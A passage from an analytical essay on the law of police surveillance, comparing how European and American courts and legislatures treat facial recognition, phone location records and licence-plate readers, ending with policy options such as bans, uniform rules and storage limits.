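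The Court still allows governments to order companies to keep data about particular groups of people or from particular places, such as stations or areas with a lot of serious crime. Once a crime comes to light, governments can also order a company to preserve the data it still has. They can order companies to keep everyone's data only for a limited time, when the country faces a serious threat to national security.

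Ireland argued, in effect, that police could not solve some crimes without the records. The Court replied that the success of criminal investigations depends on all the methods available to police, not on any single one. That reply also applies to the argument that location tracking could replace face recognition. A government that wanted to replace face recognition with phone records would need nearly everyone's records. EU governments can't order companies to keep them for that purpose, so they would have to rely on whatever companies keep for reasons such as billing. Britain has left the EU, and its ministers can require phone companies to keep such data for up to a year.

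The narrower options work only if someone knows where or when to use them. If nobody discovers a murder for a year, as happened with O'Hara, an order to preserve the data may come too late.

### A protester on the Moscow underground

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police identified him from pictures on Telegram and then found him on the underground a few days later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration.

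In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights of Glukhin, a peaceful protester. The case involved both main uses of face recognition, first to identify him from a picture and then to locate him while he was travelling. The court described his offence as minor and his protest as no danger to public order or transport safety, and concluded that neither use met a "pressing social need". It also thought that using the technology against peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting.

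The objection was that finding Glukhin mattered too little to justify face recognition. Its use would have been disproportionate even if no other method had worked. So face recognition can be wrong even when nothing could replace it, and someone who opposes it doesn't need to prove that location records would do the same job.

But the ruling doesn't prevent police from searching for a violent attacker. Strasbourg Observers (2024), a blog on the court's decisions, notes that the judges accepted detecting crime as a legitimate aim. The judges also criticised Russian law for having few limits or safeguards, so a country with better rules could expect a different result in a more serious case.

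### Do a million small intrusions add up?

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took South Wales Police to court because its cameras had probably scanned his face twice, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. The Court of Appeal ruled mostly in his favour in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), finding that the force's rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

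But Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible, since the software had deleted his data almost at once and no officer had stopped him. They added that scanning many other people did not give that effect more weight. Panopticon's *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal* quotes them as saying it was "not a question of simple multiplication".

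This is partly right. Harmless scans remain harmless however many there are, and some people who pass a camera never think about it again. But some harms clearly do grow with the number of people scanned. Between January and early September 2024, London's cameras produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces, according to Holgate and Farbey. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* reports that London's police scanned 4.2 million faces in a single year. At the 2024 rate, that many scans would produce about 126 false alerts. The true number may differ, because police changed the threshold in July 2024, more than halfway through the period the rate covers.

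Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people away from violence, was the subject of one such alert in February 2024. The software matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted that he was the wanted man but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The police later paid him a settlement. The effect on Thompson was not negligible, and police will stop wrongly matched people more often as they scan more faces.

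The scans can also discourage people who never cause an alert from attending protests and other public events. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) reports that Silkie Carlo, who directs Big Brother Watch, has avoided such events because of the cameras. Although one person's absence from a protest has little effect on anyone else, the absence of thousands would affect others.

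### What London's policy allows

London's police rewrote their policy in September 2024, after Thompson and Carlo went to court. Before each deployment, a senior officer must decide whether live cameras are likely to achieve a policing aim and whether the benefits justify the interference. The officer must refuse the deployment if a less intrusive method would do. Officers must also treat a deployment as harder to justify the more people it affects, which is a more cautious approach to numbers than the Court of Appeal took in *Bridges*.

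How much the necessity stage limits the police depends on how officers describe their aim. If they want to arrest one named man and know his phone number, they could ask to track his phone, which would involve far fewer strangers than scanning faces in a street. The argument for replacing face recognition with location tracking is probably strongest in such cases. But if the aim is to find anyone on a long watchlist who happens to walk past, live scanning will nearly always seem necessary, because hardly any other method could do it.

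Police can use the cameras in a crime hotspot, at certain security operations, or where they have intelligence that a particular person will be. To find hotspots, they divide London into hexagons about 400 metres across and choose those in the top quarter of their local area for crime, or for how fast crime is rising. They can also put cameras on access routes up to about 300 metres away. One hexagon covers about 0.1 square kilometres, and adding a 300-metre margin makes the area about seven times as large. This helps explain why an expert for Thompson and Carlo estimated that the hotspot rules allowed cameras in 85% of London, or 62% after he revised his method.

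In April 2026 Holgate and Farbey rejected the challenge. They refused to admit the expert's reports, partly because he had considered one part of the policy without its other limits. They found that the rules, unlike those in *Bridges*, were clear enough to prevent officers from acting arbitrarily.

Thompson and Carlo argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion, not that it was disproportionate, so the judges never decided whether London needs to scan so many people. They also declined to consider permanent cameras because they thought doing so would involve speculation. Page points out that the policy mainly concerns mobile deployments and will need amending if permanent cameras become common. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

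### The dispute over permanent cameras

The police argue that live scanning finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise walk past. A six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). At the Notting Hill Carnival, police also used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking their conditions. Mark Rowley, head of the London force, said in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail if it can't use technology to keep pace with criminals.

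The police also have a reasonable case on privacy. Officers learn nothing from the system about the great majority of people who pass, and unlike a phone company, it doesn't keep a history of their movements. Looking for the same wanted people by stopping pedestrians and asking their names would intrude on innocent people far more. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, supports responsible police use of face recognition if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent.

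The objectors reply that police should need a reason to check someone's identity, however quickly they do it. In August 2026, eight groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to stop introducing live face recognition, which the force had called "just another tool". Collings (2026) responds in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt* that the technology treats everyone as a suspect by default. The groups are partly concerned about how the cameras could be used in future. Unlike a van that leaves at the end of the day, a camera on a lamp post stays in place, and a later government could change what it looks for or how long it keeps the results.

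The benefits are also open to question. More than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), which is about 2,700 for each arrest. The Home Office says crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, but without figures for similar areas we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras. We also don't know how many of the 173 people arrested the police would soon have found at home without the cameras. Necessity requires the police to consider that number, though they don't need to show that it is zero.

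Police are expanding face recognition before this dispute is settled. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reported that police announced dozens of fixed cameras for central London in June 2026, and that Akiko Hart, director of the campaign group Liberty, asked them to pause until there was a law. In October, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December.

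### New laws in Europe and Britain

The EU has written some of these judgements about proportionality into law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in most cases in public places. Police may still use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. These exceptions apply only if the country has passed a law allowing them, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand.

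The list of crimes includes grievous bodily injury but not ordinary theft, so police in an EU country might be able to use live scanning to look for the man who broke someone's jaw, but not for the man who stole the meat.

The Act is less strict about searching recorded images. Police who search them for a suspect need approval within 48 hours, but not for a first attempt to identify someone from facts directly linked to a crime. Both face searches described above would probably fall under that exception. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, along with other rules for high-risk AI, until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not delay the ban on live use.

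Britain has no equivalent law yet, but on 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would introduce one, together with a new watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the law will also cover other public bodies. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the government would measure necessity and proportionality. On 17 November he was still waiting for ministers to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

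The government says police will use face recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". In the *Bridges* case, the claimant asked for a stricter rule, requiring a reasonable suspicion or a real probability that the people police wanted might be there, but the courts decided that the law didn't demand it. The new rule sounds similar but is easier to meet, because a wanted person could be present on almost any busy street in London. Police could meet it every day on Oxford Street unless Parliament requires stronger evidence.

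## What happens when the law restricts one method more than the other?

European judges can weigh a search against its benefits whatever technology the police used. American judges must first decide whether the police conducted a search at all, because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. If so, the police usually needed a warrant. If not, the Amendment doesn't require them to justify what they did. When courts treat phone records differently from faces or number plates, detectives may prefer one method for reasons unrelated to how well it works or how much it reveals.

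### What counts as a search

American courts used to decide whether police had conducted a search by looking for a physical intrusion, such as officers entering a house. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal agents had also conducted a search when they recorded a man's calls in a public phone booth without entering it. Under the test that grew out of *Katz*, police conduct a search when they intrude on something a person wants to keep private and society accepts that wish as reasonable.

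The Court then limited the test in two ways that matter for tracking. In 1976 it held that a bank customer couldn't object when the bank gave his records to the government, because by revealing his affairs to the bank, he took the risk that it would pass them on. Three years later it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers people dial. Applied strictly, this third-party rule would leave most location records unprotected, since a company usually holds them. The Court also held, in *Knotts* (1983), that police didn't conduct a search when they used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, because the driver was on public roads, where anyone could see him.

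These limits made more sense when following someone for a long time was expensive. In *Jones* (2012), police put a satellite tracker on a car for 28 days. Five justices thought such tracking invades privacy even if every journey is public, because people don't expect the police to record every trip they make.

In *Carpenter* (2018), the Court applied that view to phones. Officers investigating robberies had obtained a suspect's phone mast records without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records is a search. It refused to apply the third-party rule because the records revealed far more than a list of dialled numbers, and because people don't really choose to share records that a phone creates just by working. But the Court called its decision narrow and left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

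### Two hours of phone records

In *Chatrie*, the government argued that two hours of movements revealed too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the Court's nine justices, replied that even one trip can reveal a great deal if it is to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and police who search by place can choose those addresses. She added that an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. A time limit would also be easy to evade. If police could get six hours of data without a warrant, they might request 6 a.m. to noon, then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

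Kagan's most far-reaching point was that the small size of the police request did little to limit their power, because they could pick out two hours of data only because Google had stored everything. She called this power a "virtual panopticon". In her view, police conduct the search when they obtain the data, but judges should also consider what else the police could have obtained.

The government also argued that Chatrie had volunteered his data, because users had to switch Location History on. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompted people to do so, warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and did not explain in the prompt how often it would record their location. People carry smartphones to use what is on them, so using an app normally doesn't mean agreeing to share one's movements with the police.

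Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would abandon the *Katz* test, which he thinks leaves judges guessing about what people find private. He would instead ask whether the police had searched someone's property. Chatrie could edit, export and delete his Location History, so Gorsuch thinks it belonged to him even though Google stored it, much as a car still belongs to a driver who hands the keys to a valet. This approach protects phone records well, but it would probably protect drivers and pedestrians much less, because they don't own the photographs that a city's cameras take of them.

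Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have gone further than Kagan and ruled the search unlawful, because officers rather than a magistrate chose whose names and wider movements to obtain.

Justice Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent. He objected that the Court was ruling on a procedure police could no longer use, and that the ruling would almost certainly not help Chatrie. He also compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a client's trips in exchange for advice about where to go. He wrote that, until at least the late nineteenth century, the client could not have objected if a grand jury had demanded that record. He thought *Carpenter* was different because police in this case obtained only two hours of data, drew their search circle around a public business, and relied on a service that Chatrie could have left turned off. Justice Amy Coney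 Barrett, who accepts *Carpenter*, dissented for similar reasons.

Alito's best point is that the Court is inconsistent. It still allows police to obtain bank records without a warrant, even though card payments can show which clinic a woman visited and which church she gives money to. Kagan doesn't fully explain why phones deserve more protection. But under Alito's approach, police probably wouldn't have needed a judge's permission to list everyone whose phone was at a clinic on a given afternoon, which seems worse than an inconsistent rule.

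### What the Court left undecided

To get a warrant, police need probable cause, which means a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe what they may search. Chatrie argues that no geofence warrant can meet these conditions, because Google has to check hundreds of millions of accounts to answer it. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains that he compares it to a warrant to open every safe deposit box in a bank because one may contain contraband. If judges accept this argument, they will probably have to forbid tower dumps as well.

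In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that geofence warrants are general warrants, the unlimited kind that the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent. Kerr (2024) called the ruling astonishing in *The Fifth Circuit Shuts Down Geofence Warrants*. The Supreme Court did not overturn that ruling when it later decided *Chatrie*, and it sent the question of the Midlothian warrant back to the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia. *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on 20 October that the court had scheduled a hearing, so it had not ruled by then.

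Chatrie may lose even if the warrant was invalid, because American courts usually admit evidence that police obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this exception will apply to him. Timothy Carpenter also won in the Supreme Court, but he then lost because the police had acted in good faith.

### Number plates in Norfolk

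Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its license plate readers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026), the city had 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters. Over four and a half months, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. The police had never looked up either car except in connection with the lawsuit.

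Norfolk generally keeps the images for 21 days. The system recorded each car two or three times a day, so at any moment it would hold about 40 to 60 sightings of each car. Over 21 days, a phone company would have logged about 2,100 positions for one phone at the rate in *Carpenter*, and Google would have logged about 15,000.

In January 2026 the judge ruled for the city. He accepted that plate readers could become intrusive enough to violate the Constitution, but his answer for Norfolk was "not today". According to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), which supports the drivers' appeal, his reason was that the cameras don't capture the whole of people's movements. But he rejected the city's claim that the drivers had no right to sue because police had never searched for their plates. He found it was enough that the city had photographed their cars and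 stored the images.

Most American courts have reached the same result. The Fifth Circuit found no search in *Porter*, another plate-reader case, in March 2026. But the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) notes that several judges have warned that larger networks, or networks that use more AI, could change the result. In 2025 one of them wrote that such surveillance could become too intrusive at some point, and asked when that would be.

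If whether a camera network is legal depends on how much of a person's movements it captures, a city can keep adding cameras and find out only afterwards that it has added too many. This is a serious weakness in these rulings. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit ruled against Baltimore's planes, which filmed almost the whole city. Norfolk's cameras cover far less, but nobody knows how many it would take to match the planes.

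All this came before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, and lawyers disagree about what the decision means for plate readers. In The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target after Supreme Court reins in*, Michael Soyfer, who represents the Norfolk drivers, argues that the Court was concerned about what a whole database makes possible, and that plate records are just as "retrospective and indiscriminate" as Google's. Flock replies that its cameras take single pictures of vehicles in public, while a phone reveals continuous movements in public and private places.

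Each side can find support in Kagan's opinion. She rejected the idea that a search begins only when an intrusion goes too far, which undermines the reasoning in Norfolk. But she also distinguished the beeper in *Knotts* partly because it followed a car on public roads, and a plate reader never follows anyone indoors. *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) had already set out the drivers' appeal to the Fourth Circuit in April. That court, which has to decide whether Chatrie's warrant was valid, can also decide whether police need a warrant for plates.

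### What courts and states say about faces

In 1973 the Supreme Court wrote that nobody can reasonably expect that "his face will be a mystery to the world". The case was about whether a grand jury could demand a recording of someone's voice, but the remark makes it hard to argue that police conduct a search when they compare a face on camera with mugshots they already have. Courts have controlled face recognition more through other rules, such as requiring adequate evidence before an arrest and, in New Jersey, requiring that defendants be told about a face search.

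Ferguson and Cavanaugh both argue that courts should treat using face recognition to track someone differently from using it to identify a single face. Ferguson thinks that current Fourth Amendment law offers little protection against identifying one face, and he wants legislatures to provide more. But using faces to follow someone through a city resembles the phone tracking in *Carpenter*. Cavanaugh's argument about combining many matches leads to a similar conclusion.

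*Chatrie* suggests a slightly different line. If a small request from a comprehensive database is still a search, then requesting one clip of a man from the New Orleans camera network should be treated the same as requesting a month of clips, because the network could have supplied the month. A gallery of mugshots contains no such history, however many times police search it. On this reading, the type of database matters more than the number of matches. No court has to accept that reading, and a judge could again object that the cameras film only public places.

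Some states and cities restrict police use of face recognition more than the Constitution does, while others don't restrict it at all. San Francisco banned its police from using it in 2019, and Boston followed in 2020. Massachusetts requires a court order for most face searches. Maine prohibits most government uses but lets police request a search when they have probable cause to believe that an unknown person in an image committed a serious crime. Montana passed a law in 2023 that generally requires a warrant and bans continuous face surveillance. Virginia restricted local police in 2021 but relaxed the rules a year later.

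### Which search will a detective try first?

The table shows roughly how the Fourth Amendment applied to each method in late 2026.

| What police do | Is it a search? |
|---|---|
| Demand phone locations from a company, even for an hour | Yes, after *Chatrie* |
| Look up a car in a plate-reader database | Usually not, according to most courts so far |
| Compare one face with a gallery of mugshots | Probably not |
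| Retrieve someone's past movements by face | Unsettled, though Ferguson and Cavanaugh argue that it should be |
| Follow clothing and build through recorded video | Unsettled |
| Buy phone locations from a data broker | Unsettled, and agencies have bought them without warrants |

Suppose a detective has a clear picture of a robber's face and good reason to think he was carrying a phone. A location search would take four hours of paperwork and has a 40% chance of success. A face search would take 15 minutes and has a 30% chance. The location search therefore averages ten hours of work per success and the face search 50 minutes, so she will run the face search first even though it is less likely to work.

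This may be a good outcome, since the face search was also less intrusive in the football example. But the law doesn't reliably lead police to the less intrusive method. A detective now needs a warrant, except in an emergency, to get an hour of one suspect's approximate locations from phone mast records, but in Norfolk she can look up three weeks of sightings of his car without one.

The difference in legal restrictions is greatest in the Fifth Circuit, which includes New Orleans. Under that court's rulings, police cannot use geofence warrants but can search plate-reader records without a warrant. New Orleans law also restricts how the city's police use face recognition. A detective there who considered only legal obstacles would start with plate-reader records, whether or not the suspect had a car.

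### What police did when cities banned face recognition

A city that bans face recognition gives police the opposite incentive, to use phone location, license plates or software that tracks people by their clothing. Veritone designed Track, one such program, with these restrictions in mind, and MIT Technology Review reported that it had about 400 customers, including police departments and universities. That is good evidence of demand for a substitute, but we can't tell from it how many of those customers work where face recognition is illegal, or whether they would otherwise have searched for faces.

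Police have also asked others to run face searches for them. In 2024 The Washington Post found that a neighbouring force had given police in Austin, Texas, the results of at least 13 face searches after the city's ban. San Francisco's police had asked other agencies to run at least five, none of which produced a match. New Orleans officers similarly relied on Project NOLA.

These cases show that some officers look for a way around a ban, but they involve only eighteen searches in two large cities over several years, compared with the 8,000 a month that agencies run on Florida's shared system. Unless police kept many more searches secret, the bans probably prevented most of the face searches that officers would otherwise have run. Nobody has counted how many of those searches officers replaced with plate or phone searches, so the claim that bans only move surveillance elsewhere has not been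 properly tested.

### Buying records instead of demanding them

NC Criminal Law points out that the Starbucks app collects precise locations, and that police would now normally need a warrant to demand them. The police might not need one if they bought similar data from a broker instead. Just Security notes that the Court did not address buying data in *Chatrie*.

Supporters of letting the government buy location data without a warrant argue that brokers sell it willingly to anyone, so the government isn't forcing a company to hand anything over. U.S. agencies have relied on this argument. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it could buy, and that it had allowed its staff to search Americans' phone locations five times in two and a half years. Border officials and some local police have also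 bought such data.

But the phone's owner loses the same privacy whether the police buy her location data or demand it. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the Court refused to say that people had truly shared their locations with the phone company or Google. It would be strange if they had shared them more fully with a broker they had never heard of. Soyfer thinks *Chatrie* could affect these purchases. Even so, the Fourth Amendment limits what the government does, and a court may decide that buying the data isn't a search.

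Legislators can act before that decision. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate didn't vote on it. Montana passed its own restriction in 2025.

### Banning face recognition alone

Banning one method might seem pointless if police can use others, as Schneier argued in 2020. It could even make things worse. In the football example, the face search showed an examiner about 20 lookalikes, while the tower dump listed 15,000 phones. A ban that stopped 500 such face searches would spare about 10,000 people, but if police then ran one extra tower dump, they would collect details about more people than that.

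Supporters of bans reasonably reply that substitutes are never perfect. Police may have no phone or plate to search for, or may not think a minor crime is worth a warrant. Face recognition can also cause harms that its substitutes wouldn't. A search for people near the Detroit watch shop, for instance, would hardly have led police to Robert Williams, who wasn't there. Since *Chatrie*, American police have also needed a warrant for the most obvious phone-based substitutes, so a ban on face recognition is harder to get around than it was when Schneier was writing.

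They can also reply that faces are a special case. The woman who left her phone in the kitchen can avoid the other methods but can't easily hide her face, and a ban protects people like her. Hartzog would ban the technology for much the same reason.

These replies justify passing a ban before anything better is available. They don't show that a ban is enough, because police could still follow the woman by her coat from camera to camera until she got home.

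### The same rules for every identifier

Legislators could instead base rules on what police want to find out, with one rule for naming a person in a picture, another for listing everyone at a place, and a third for reconstructing where someone has been. Each would apply whether police used a face, a phone, a number plate or a jacket. A company couldn't avoid such a law by inventing a new way to recognise people.

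The difficulty is deciding how much tracking is too much. Kagan refused to draw a line between two hours and six days, partly because any line would be arbitrary and hard for officers to apply. Legislatures are better placed to draw one, because they can choose a somewhat arbitrary number, as they do with speed limits. A law could, for example, require a warrant to retrieve more than ten sightings of a person in a month. Officers would then know the rule before they searched, unlike the police in Norfolk. Alito would presumably prefer this too, since he thinks legislatures should take the lead on new technology.

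Common rules shouldn't cover everything. For example, requiring other evidence before a line-up helps lookalikes but does little for bystanders in a geofence search. The case for common rules is based on how much police learn, and each method still needs safeguards against the particular mistakes it can lead to.

A broad law is also harder to pass and keep, because it affects more companies and more police work. In December 2020 New Orleans banned both face recognition and characteristic tracking, which would have stopped police from switching between them. The council reversed most of that ban in July 2022. Legislators who try to treat every method alike may also settle on the weakest rule that all the companies can accept. A city could then lose its ban on face recognition and get only a requirement that officers fill in a form.

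### Keeping fewer records

The remaining option is to limit what cameras and companies record and how long they keep it. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026) describes plate-reader data flowing into connected databases that keep it for different periods, so one city's limit may not help much if another agency has a copy. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 led Norfolk to cut its storage from 30 days to 21, and the city's police now share the data only with other law enforcement agencies in the state. But images that officers download can be kept longer.

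New Hampshire has a much stricter law. Police there generally have to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it matches a car they are looking for. They can still catch someone driving a stolen car past a camera, but they can't check a week after a burglary which cars were nearby. The law rules out this kind of reverse search for all crimes, including murder.

Storage limits do little to restrict a single search of mugshots, because that search needs no record of anyone's movements. The equivalent for face recognition is to limit which photographs police may search. A short time limit on keeping photographs would not have helped Trevis Williams, whose photograph was only a week old, but a rule limiting searches to photographs of convicted people might have.

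A legislature can combine the three responses, starting with whichever has enough votes. Montana has done part of this by requiring warrants for face searches and restricting purchases of location data. A city that can pass only a ban on face recognition should probably pass it, but the ban should also cover software that follows people by their clothing and build, because police can run that software on the same cameras the next day.
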